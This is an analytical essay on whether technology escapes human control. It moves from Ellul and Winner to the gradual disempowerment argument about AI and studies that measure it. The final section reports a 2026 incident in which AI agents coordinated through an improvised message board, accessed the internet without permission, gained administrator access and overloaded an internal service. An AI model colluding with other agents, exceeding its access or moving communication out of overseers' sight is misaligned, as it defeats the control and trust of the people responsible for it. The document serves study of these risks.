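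| Self-augmentation | Each technique creates problems that call for more techniques | Tests produce a mass of data, so schools buy software to analyse it, which makes further tests practical |
| Monism | Techniques form one whole, so people cannot keep the good effects and drop the bad | Ministers who want to compare schools also get teachers who drill pupils for the test |
| Linking of techniques | Each technique needs others in order to work | Tests need publishers, scoring machines and statisticians |
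| Universalism | Techniques spread to every country and every part of life | Other countries copy the tests, and schools extend them to art and music |
| Autonomy | People judge techniques only by technical standards | Scores settle what counts as a good education |

Automatism is the trait that removes human decision. Managers or engineers measure what each method requires and produces, calculate which is most efficient, and adopt it. Once they have the figures, they no more decide which method is best than they decide that 4 is greater than 3. They could still pick a worse method, but they rarely want to, because armies that do so lose wars and factories that do so sell less.

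This argument skips a step, because somebody has to decide what to measure. Suppose a doctor can see 40 patients a day in short appointments, which solve the patient's problem half the time, or 24 in long ones, which solve it 90 percent of the time. Short appointments are better if the clinic counts patients seen (40 to 24), but long ones are better if it counts problems solved (21.6 to 20). The clinic can't calculate which method is best until it has decided what its goal is. Ellul therefore needs a further claim, that people stop making this decision, perhaps because patients seen are easier to count than problems solved.

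### Technological drift

Winner accepted that people make choices about technology, but he thought they choose much less than they suppose. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and herders soon bought their own. They could now round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer went wild, and then only an organised team on snowmobiles could catch them.

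The herds also shrank, possibly because the chase overstrained pregnant females. Snowmobiles and their upkeep cost cash, so many families had to sell their animals and eventually leave herding. A community that had been very equal quickly divided into winners and losers, and some former herders became unemployed, which had been unheard of there.

The snowmobile did what the Skolts bought it to do, but it also had effects they did not choose. Winner used the term "technological drift" for this pattern, in which people adopt many innovations for narrow reasons and produce a combined result nobody planned.

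Drift causes a particular problem for democracies. In the usual American theory of politics, people who share an interest organise to defend it. But they can't do this until they know that their interest is at risk, and by then the change may be irreversible, leaving only compensation to ask for. Social scientists, for example, didn't begin asking in earnest how television affected children until children had been watching it for almost thirty years.

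Some of these effects were easy to foresee. Anyone could have predicted that cities would become noisier, but nobody acted in time. Winner thought this was because industrial societies rely on inventions to do more than their inventors intended. These societies want the unplanned benefits, so they put up with the unplanned harms and call the whole process progress. He therefore doubted that more research into side effects or better-informed pressure groups would be enough to restore control.

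The snowmobile case supports drift better than determinism. Pelto found that neither technology nor culture alone could explain what happened, since some herders adapted much better than others. The case answers the first of the two test questions unusually clearly, because a snowmobile has no goals of its own. The second is harder to answer. A family that gave up its snowmobile could no longer catch wild reindeer, so going back alone was almost impossible. But the machines also brought obvious economic benefits, and the herders might have kept them even if they had been free to go back together.

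### The technological imperative

Some of the changes a technology brings are requirements rather than side effects. A car is useless without roads, fuel and repair shops. In Winner's account, people who want a certain result and have chosen a means to it must also supply everything the means needs to work. He called this the technological imperative. It can create shortages, as when surgeons learned to transplant hearts and hearts became scarce. The government of a poor country may also act on it in advance, by reorganising schools and working life for industries that haven't arrived yet.

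The imperative has moral force as well. Once people depend on electricity for heating and hospitals, they must have enough power stations, and anyone who objects to the next one seems malicious or mad. A society can end up making enormous investments this way, which it would have rejected if it had seen them all at the start.

This logic is conditional, so people can escape it by giving up the result they wanted, but that can become harder over time. A town could go back to gas with little trouble in the first year of electric lighting, but not fifty years later, for much the same reasons that Hughes gave for momentum.

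### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for cases where people change their goals to fit the means they already have, rather than choosing their goals first, as they would normally expect to. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, describe how this happens to goals that are admirable but vague. Almost everyone wants children to be educated, for instance, but "educated" gradually stops meaning wise and comes to mean having skills that schools can measure and employers will pay for.

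Reverse adaptation follows several patterns. The organisations that run a large system may come to shape the markets they sell in, the bodies that regulate them, the mission they serve, and the needs they claim to meet. Electricity supply, which Winner used to illustrate the imperative, can show all four. For example, a company might build a nuclear power station, which is expensive and works best at a steady output.

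- **Markets.** The company needs customers for decades, so it signs long contracts that leave rival suppliers with nobody to sell to.
- **Regulators.** It can't afford to insure itself fully against a major accident, so it asks for a legal limit on what it would have to pay. The United States Congress passed such a limit, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957. Hanks and Hanks say that the full cost of insurance would have been prohibitive.
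- **Needs.** Demand falls at night, when the station is still running, so the company offers cheap rates to households that install electric heating.
- **Mission.** When the region's steelworks closes, the company looks for another large customer, much as IG Farben looked for someone to buy its petrol.

By this stage the households do need the station, because they have electric heaters. They have the heaters because the station had power to sell at night.

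Ordinary companies also lobby and advertise, so these patterns alone do not prove that anyone's goals have changed. The liability limit is weaker evidence than it appears, because Congress wanted private companies to invest in nuclear power and may have decided to subsidise them. More convincing evidence would be a goal that people wrote down before they built a system and later replaced with a different one that the system happened to serve.

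### Is technology already out of control?

Heystee applies Ellul's ideas to warnings about AI, particularly those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Bostrom and the Center fear that a future AI system could escape human control. Heystee argues that technology has already escaped it, and that they misunderstand the danger in three ways.

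First, they look for a particular machine, but the drive for efficiency runs through schools, offices and governments, so "there is no machine that we could switch off". Second, they assume that people can still steer the development of AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers. Third, they place the loss of control in the future. He avoids the word "rogue", which suggests a machine that defies people, because in Ellul's account most people cooperate willingly. He does not dismiss the danger of a rogue superintelligence, and defers to the experts on it. He worries that warnings about it persuade people that they are in control now.

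The first point describes the systemic account well, but the second depends on a flawed example. Following Ellul, Heystee says that nuclear energy could not have developed without the bomb, because the technical problems of the bomb came first. But Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb. The bomb came before the nuclear power station because governments at war were willing to pay for it.

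The third point rests on the claim that modern society is organised for efficiency and not for human ends. Even if this is true, it does not follow that technology is out of control. Heystee defines something as out of control if it acts against people's interests or purposes and they have no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. Engineers can dam a river, though it isn't organised for human ends. Serving human ends doesn't guarantee control either, since an ambulance exists entirely for those ends and is still out of control when its brakes fail. Efficiency also can't replace human ends altogether, because a method has to be efficient at producing something, as with the doctor's appointments.

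Winner has a better argument in reverse adaptation. He says that schools and workplaces teach people to want what a technological society is good at providing. If so, people could get everything they ask for and still lack control, because control includes the ability to set and replace goals. This is possible, but very difficult to test. Other societies shape people's goals too, and a medieval farmer who wanted what his priest and landlord approved of was not obviously freer.

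A more practical test is whether people who do form a different goal can achieve it. Americans decided in the 1960s and 1970s that they wanted cleaner air, and their laws greatly reduced pollution from cars and factories. But many of them could not have stopped driving, because their suburbs had no other transport. People seem to have lost control of some parts of the system and kept it in others, so each case needs its own investigation.

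### Objections to Ellul

Ellul often wrote as if technique were a person that causes social change, makes its own morality and tolerates no judgement from outside. According to The New Atlantis, when experts discussed his ideas at a conference in Santa Barbara in 1962, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong complained that he made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Heystee says that Ellul did not mean this literally, and tries to rewrite his claims as statements about what people do, but admits that he can't always do so, especially for autonomy. This is a serious problem, because autonomy is the trait that matters most for control, and it has no mechanism unless people are part of the explanation. Describing technique as a person can also hide the officials and executives who made the decisions.

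Another objection is that no evidence could prove Ellul wrong. One sociologist who reviewed the book said that its thesis was largely true by definition, and some of its examples support this. Ellul says that a driver who uses a car to kill a neighbour isn't making bad use of technique, because the act isn't technique at all. In the same way, if a manager makes a real choice between two methods, that choice doesn't count as technical. Technical decisions then leave no room for choice by definition, and the interesting question is how many decisions are technical in this sense. Researchers could study that by counting how often organisations knowingly turn down the cheaper or faster option, and finding out what happens to those that do.

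Ellul was more cautious in his foreword, where he wrote that events might prove him wrong and that he was describing what would happen if people failed to assert themselves. Some of his admirers think he exaggerated on purpose, which would excuse some of his odder claims, such as that jazz enslaves its listeners. But that reading also makes the book a warning about where society could end up, rather than evidence that people have already lost control.

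The most damaging objection comes from historians and sociologists, who have repeatedly found that users and politicians influenced how particular technologies developed. The early bicycle had a huge front wheel and suited athletic young men, but many other people found it frightening or impossible to ride, and manufacturers eventually settled on the lower design still used today. London's local councils kept the city's electricity companies small for decades. The critic Evgeny Morozov concluded that people should stop talking about technology in general and look at what particular technologies do.

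Hanks and Hanks defend Ellul against a similar objection, that America's environmental laws show that people control technology. They say he never denied such successes, but thought they took place within a larger system that no person or group controls. This may be true, but anyone could say the same about any success. Ellul's followers need to explain what pushes the larger system in one direction, and under what conditions it doesn't.

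### Competition as the missing mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed that both sides could be right at different scales. Users and politicians may decide what a bicycle looks like, but over centuries and across whole societies, military and economic competition pushes everyone towards the technologies that make them powerful. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replied, in a February 2025 discussion with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

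The mechanism starts when a new technology appears that every group is free to ignore. One group adopts it and gains an advantage. The others then have to copy that group or lose land, customers or other resources to it. After enough rounds, most of the remaining groups have adopted the technology, whatever they valued to begin with. This can happen even if nobody worships efficiency and technique has no will of its own.

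Japan, for example, could do without a modern army and modern industries only while nobody was in a position to punish it for lacking them. Its rulers considered guns a threat to the samurai and the feudal order, and Hanks and Hanks describe how the rulers suppressed guns for a long time while the country was closed to most of the world. In 1853 an American naval squadron that included steam warships arrived and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. By 1868 the old government had fallen, and its successors were building a modern army and modern industries as fast as they could.

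How quickly competition forces a response depends on what happens to those who fall behind. Suppose ten countries have economies of the same size, all growing at 2 percent a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3 percent. After a century its economy is (1.03 / 1.02)^100 ≈ 2.7 times the size of each of the others, and its share of the total has risen from 10 to about 23 percent. The change is large but slow, and the other nine countries are richer than before and still free to live as they like. If the first country uses its wealth to conquer them, or if they fear that it will, they have to respond much sooner.

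Dafoe's argument is therefore strongest under certain conditions:

1. The technology gives a real advantage in a contest that matters. An army must worry about its rival's new missile, but a school has little to fear from another school's new whiteboards.
2. Rivals can reach one another. Japan lost this protection in 1853.
3. The rivals have no agreement that they can verify, and no authority above them that can enforce one.
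4. Refusing is costly enough to outweigh whatever people dislike about the technology, and the cost arrives before they have found another way to compete.

People can check each of these, which is a great improvement on Ellul's theory. Unlike his, this theory also predicts that restraint will last where competition is weak or where rivals can hold each other to an agreement, and that it will collapse where neither is true.

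The argument from competition has limits. Competition favours whatever wins, so a technology could spread even if it left every country worse off. Competition also leaves many details open. Chicago and London both adopted electricity but organised it very differently, and London remained a great city. Leaders also act on their beliefs about the competition, which may be wrong. Dotson (2015) points to research on how people come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable. If two governments each wrongly believe that the other is racing to build a weapon, both will build it, and each will take the other's weapon as proof that it was right.

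Competition also explains AI development better than self-augmentation does. Heystee says that, on Ellul's view, language-processing software came from the need to handle growing amounts of data, not from curiosity or the desire for money. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's account of chief executives who would lose their investors if they stopped developing AI. Growing amounts of data may explain why such software is useful, but not why a company worried about its own product would hurry to release the next one.

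### Does Ellul rule out resistance?

Winner (2024), in *Effective Resistance to Technology*, a paper for a conference of the Jacques Ellul Society, returned to Ellul almost fifty years after his own book. He found that Ellul called for rebellion but never said what the rebels should do. Karl Marx wrote a long study of capitalism, *Das Kapital*, and shorter works that told readers what to do about it, such as *The Communist Manifesto*, but Ellul wrote no equivalent of the shorter works. Instead of proposing a different kind of machine or institution, he turned to Christian faith, which he believed could give people hope even when they saw no practical way out. Winner concedes that Ellul's books haven't gone out of date, because Ellul rarely discussed particular devices.

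Winner prefers resistance that offers people an alternative. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s also worked on renewable energy, so they could say where the electricity would come from. Resistance that only destroys can leave its target harder to attack, as another of his examples shows. In the 1770s, indigenous people near San Luis Obispo in California set fire to the straw roofs of a Spanish mission that had taken their land and forced them to work. The priests rebuilt it with clay tiles.

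Ellul was more active than his theory might suggest. The New Atlantis reports that he campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. In later essays he proposed an "ethics of nonpower", in which "man will agree not to do all he is capable of", but he did not explain how people would come to agree. Dafoe's mechanism shows why reaching agreement is the difficult part. A town that refuses to build hotels on its beach gives up some income, but a country that gives up a powerful weapon while its rivals keep theirs may be conquered. The country would therefore need to know that its rivals were giving theirs up too.

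## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

Competition forced Japan's new rulers to build factories and an army, but it also made them depend on ordinary people. They introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873 because a modern state needed literate workers and many soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and other AI safety researchers, argues that if states and companies could compete without people, humanity might permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

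*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence alone is not enough, since city dwellers depend completely on farmers but can still buy from someone else or vote for a different farm policy. Evidence that people rely heavily on AI therefore supports only part of the argument.

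### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which in plain terms are:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought in order to function.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both of these influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
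4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original. A factory owner who mistreats workers risks a strike, and a king who loses the loyalty of his army may lose his throne. Workers and soldiers have this power because the owner and the king need them, whatever their legal rights. Every large society so far has needed most of its people, so nobody knows how institutions would behave if they didn't need them.

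Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI, much as in Dafoe's account, because those that keep people in jobs that AI does faster and more cheaply will lose ground to those that don't.

### Economy, culture and the state

Most people live on wages, and companies make what people with wages will buy. Suppose two freight companies compete for the same contracts. One has a manager approve every price, which takes an hour, while the other lets its software agree on prices in a second. The first company will soon have to drop the manager or lose its customers. If this happens throughout the economy, wages shrink, and more spending comes from automated businesses buying chips, electricity and land from one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people are richer than today but control very little of the economy, from absolute disempowerment,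 where they struggle to afford food and housing.

Economic models differ on whether AI would replace nearly all labour. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) simulated the shift from human workers to AI under several standard descriptions of how an economy combines labour and capital. In one, AI gradually replaced human workers, and in another it did so faster the more easily companies could substitute AI for people. But in a third, diminishing returns eventually limited AI's advantage and people kept some of the work. The simulations can't establish which description is right.

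Culture has needed people to spread it, so ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear with those people. The Shakers, an American religious movement, required all members to be celibate, and they dwindled from several thousand to a handful. AI systems can write songs, news and sermons, and can pass ideas to other AI systems, so a harmful idea might no longer need healthy human followers to spread. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal critique that rejects much of the argument, accepts this point but adds that people would still be the audience and could reward the culture they like as long as they have money.

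Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have needed most others to tolerate being governed. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and automated surveillance could make public consent less important. Some of the damage might be mundane. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* describes a government agency that receives a million coherent submissions, all written by AI within the provider's rules. Each submission is acceptable on its own, so a better-behaved model would not help, but the agency can't cope with the volume. Its officials would probably have to use AI to read them, so AI would be both writing and reading the submissions to a public consultation.

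### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues argue, for example, that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in tax, $70 billion from workers' wages and spending and $30 billion from AI companies. Diverting scarce electricity from towns to data centres would cut tax revenue from workers by 10 percent and raise revenue from AI companies by 5 percent. The government would lose $7 billion and gain $1.5 billion, a net loss of $5.5 billion.

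Twenty years later, workers provide $10 billion and AI companies $90 billion. The same plan now costs the government $1 billion and brings in $4.5 billion, so it gains $3.5 billion. If w is the share of revenue that comes from workers, the plan pays for itself when

0.05 × (1 − w) > 0.10 × w, or w < 1/3.

The harm to each worker hasn't changed, and neither has the law. The government may still reject the plan because voters would punish it, but it no longer has a financial reason to side with the workers.

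Some states already rely on income that does not come from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the AI-funded state to oil producers such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments earn most of their money from oil and so have less reason to look after the public. Political scientists still disagree about how far oil is to blame. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what happens when a state does not need its people at all.

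The transition might also go less smoothly than the example suggests, because replacing workers could leave the government short of money. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of the cost of employing a worker goes to the state in tax, and profits are taxed far less. Suppose a British company replaces a worker who costs £60,000 a year with an AI service that costs £20,000. The state loses about £20,000 in tax. If the company keeps the £40,000 it saves as profit and pays 25 percent corporation tax, the state gets £10,000 back. The state may get almost nothing from the £20,000 fee if the AI provider is American.

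A government in this position has a strong reason to slow automation or tax it. The proposed token tax, a charge on the use of AI, follows this logic, and its proponents want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive. But a successful token tax would also make the state depend on AI companies for its income, which is the danger in the comparison with oil states. The tax would help citizens only if something other than the government's finances, such as elections, ensured that they kept receiving the money.

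### Why one system might not correct another

People usually turn to the government when companies behave badly, and to the press, the courts or protest when the government does. Kulveit and colleagues think these remedies could fail at the same time.

| What goes wrong | Usual remedy | What could weaken the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop serving people | Regulation and taxes | The government relies on AI companies for revenue and military strength |
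| The government ignores its citizens | Elections, strikes and protests | A strike costs little when AI does the work, and AI-written media make it harder for people to agree on a complaint |
| Culture turns against people's interests | Schools, public broadcasters and what people choose to buy | People have less to spend, and the government may prefer a distracted public |

The connections between the economy, government and culture can also work in people's favour. A government that still answers to voters could tax AI profits and share out the proceeds, and people could then use that money to influence what companies make and what the media produce. Kulveit and colleagues show that harm could spread from one system to another, but they don't show that it would spread faster than corrections would.

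### Related scenarios

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He worried that AI would make people much better at achieving what they can measure, while what they really want is harder to measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crimes without reducing crime. People would notice at first and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for anyone to tell whether they were working. His account adds a reason why people might not realise anything was wrong. It also assumes that AI pursues a poor substitute for what people want, so it lies between the agent-centred and systemic accounts.

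In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of companies that automate their management and trade mainly with one another. Each makes money for its shareholders, but together they expand too quickly for people to understand or stop, and they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch pointed out that nobody in particular has to be responsible. If regulators closed one of the companies, another would take over its business, and the process would continue much as before.

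Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) is about accumulating damage. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society until a series of shocks causes it to collapse. People become economically useless in Kulveit and colleagues' account, but they need not in this one. They could lose control because the institutions they would use to respond to a crisis had stopped working.

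### Would obedient AI prevent it?

Many AI safety researchers doubt that gradual disempowerment could happen if AI systems did what their users asked, so they would answer no to the first of the two test questions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the critics' case in the most detail. If human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't require them to give up their property, since they can let AI manage it without supervision and keep the profits. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Each of them could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and if they learned that they would all lose everything, they would have excellent reasons to cooperate. The paper concludes that a small group of people would probably end up with enormous power. Its guess is that everyone losing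 power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of several replies from supporters of the argument, made in the comments on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post, is that obedient AI would not necessarily make people wise. A person who doesn't want to question a cherished belief or hear bad news can tell an AI not to raise the subject, and an obedient AI would keep quiet. There is also some evidence that users like being misled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that competes for users' approval therefore has a reason to provide more of these conversations.

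But another commenter argues that not everyone has to take good advice from their AI. If only 1 percent of people did, humanity's influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, which would be terrible, but those people would keep their influence and could help the others.

A second reply is that an AI can obey one person at the expense of another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures this by how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. Suppose a warehouse worker can send a trolley to any of four equally available loading bays, which gives the worker log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence. If a robot does exactly what a colleague wants but keeps two of the bays blocked to the worker, the worker's influence halves to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The robot might still deliver trolleys to all four bays, so a measure that counted only which bays were in use would show no change.

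The critique itself describes how everyone might lose out. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt those companies' systems for sale. The systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who hand over the most to the systems get ahead of their neighbours, and come to believe that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. They prefer AI that plays down the long-term consequences. More careful people use AI less and become a shrinking minority. This scenario is more concrete than anything in the six claims, but it requires AI to have some goals of its own. According to the critique, mild misalignment is also unlikely to last for years while millions of very capable AI systems are available to help correct it.

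The sceptics have the better argument about humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in enough detail how a president or the owner of an AI company would lose power to systems that obeyed them. A commenter asked for one simple, plausible story of how this could happen, but no reply settled the matter. The objection is much weaker for everybody else. Control is held by particular people, so a citizen whose work, taxes and consent no longer matter has lost it whether the country is run by machines or by ten people who own them.

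### Whether it would be bad

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions the assumption that people should keep making decisions. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI shared their aims, they might get more of what they wanted by letting it decide. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful decline in human power could even be good from an impartial point of view, just as few people regret that the English aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution.

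The comparison with aristocrats is less comforting than it looks, because those who lost their estates had the same abilities and legal rights as the people who replaced them, and could still become lawyers or marry industrialists. The power they lost also went to other people rather than to AI. Handing decisions to AI would be safer if people kept the skills and institutions they would need to take those decisions back.

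*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead challenges the first claim, that institutions currently serve people fairly well. The argument depends on people still having enough influence to correct mistakes. In a dictatorship, most people have little political influence to lose, and AI might change their lives less than the argument implies. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that AI threatens whatever influence people now have, but estimating the damage would require a realistic view of how much influence they have.

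### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh have left out most of politics. In their scenarios, each problem makes the next one worse while the public stays passive. He points out that people have often resisted new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

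Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies, so both might intervene earlier. Predictions could also change the outcome, because if enough people believe that AI is about to make them powerless, they may act in time to stop it. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", meaning a break in social life caused by the expectation of advanced AI rather than by the technology itself.

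Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make revolt hopeless, because a government with automated security forces would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Jedlička considers their discussion too brief to answer his objection. But his own examples suggest that resistance works best while people are still needed. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios couldn't make good films without them. The Luddites had much less, and they failed to stop the machines from spreading. If that is right, people would have to organise before most of them had been badly hurt, when it is usually harder to start a movement.

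Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unresisted, but no good reason to expect resistance to succeed.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. They expect its effects on the economy to take decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but hospitals, banks and courts have to change their procedures, training and legal responsibilities before using them for important work. American factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will want to keep control of AI because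 unreliable systems make expensive mistakes. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

Their view of agency is a better objection to the agent-centred account than to gradual disempowerment, in which competition between people causes most of the harm. Slow adoption would give governments more time to respond, but it doesn't refute the argument, because large technical systems have often gained momentum over decades and slow changes are easy to ignore.

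The prediction about jobs matters more. If people can really check what AI does and overrule it, they haven't lost control, and the third claim is wrong. If they approve recommendations they have no time to understand, they keep their jobs but have little influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. These figures would help, though a low rate of overrides could mean either that people aren't really checking or that the AI is usually right. An organisation could test whether people are checking by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong.

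### Attempts to measure disempowerment

In the largest measurement so far, Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would hand moral judgements to the AI, or would let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. On a test set, over 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale.

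Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the classifier found signs that users had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 percent it found signs that they had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

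In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because people trusted AI more, or because different people were submitting ratings. Two of the study's four authors worked for Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study provides little evidence about institutions. It also excludes most loss of skill by design. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation doesn't count as disempowered, because they still get where they want to go. That is reasonable for an individual, but by the same standard a country whose engineers had all forgotten how to run the power grid wouldn't count as disempowered until the software running it failed.

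Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a way to study groups. They look at decisive coalitions, meaning sets of members who can settle a question if they agree, and ask how many there are, how small they can be, and who is in them. Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members are enough, which gives ten smallest possible coalitions. The composition changes as AI systems replace the people:

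| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member committee with two AI members, the three people can still win every vote if they all agree. Replacing one more person with an AI is no bigger a change than any other replacement, but it ends human control of the committee because the two remaining people can't decide anything without an AI's support.

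Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest danger, and counting votes would miss it. For example, five people might hold all the votes but choose from three options that an AI selected from a hundred. Moon and Boudreaux include this as a third way for people to lose influence, alongside removing people and adding AI members. Their model ends in a state where a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI, so anyone using the model also has to check who belongs to it. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" based on the model, but it has not yet produced figures for any real institution.

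*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies a similar approach to one person with an AI adviser. Its index is the difference between what the person could have achieved alone and what they can expect to achieve after relying on the advice, both judged by the goals they started with. If someone could have reached 70 points alone but can now expect 55, the index is 15. Using the original goals keeps the adviser from improving its score by persuading the person to want less, but it also means the index doesn't account for good reasons to change one's goals.

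In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how long the process would take. The simulated governments concentrate on visible crises, let AI handle more of the work, and lose the experts who could have planned ahead. They reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions.

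These dates depend on how fast Sahoo assumes human abilities decay. In a simpler calculation, a government that loses 4 percent of its remaining expertise each year has lost half after about 17 years, while one that loses 2.3 percent a year takes about 30. To make a real forecast, researchers would have to measure how quickly government departments lose expertise and how quickly they rebuild it when they try.

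### Which claims have evidence

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Strikes, conscription and some oil-rich states, though other explanations are possible | How institutions would treat people they didn't need at all |
| AI will replace most human work and thought | AI already does a growing share of some work, especially software | That it will replace nearly all of it, on which economic models disagree |
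| Competition will punish those who keep people in charge | Many historical cases of states and companies that had to copy their rivals | That regulation or agreements won't be able to prevent it |
| Drift in one system will make the others worse | Plausible examples of harm spreading, and equally plausible examples of correction | That harm will spread faster |
| People will lose influence permanently | Simulations whose authors chose the key numbers | All of it |

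The evidence is strongest for the early steps and weakest for the last one, which is the step that would make gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe. Researchers could start testing the first claim fairly soon. If the argument is right, governments that come to rely on AI companies for more of their revenue will begin to neglect services that voters want but the companies don't need, such as schools for children who will never work in the industry. If those services fare as well as they do elsewhere, voting protects people better than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

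## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Gradual disempowerment would take years, and nobody has a completed case to study. The attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took only days. An agent here means a single run of an AI model that can use a computer to carry out a task. OpenAI and three outside researchers each published a detailed report on the attack on 26 August 2026. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

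### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service that supplies agents with software, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents came across the note and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. OpenAI's technical report sets out what followed:

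| Date | The agents | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed the forbidden access and the messages at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the internal service | On-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and its message board, and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
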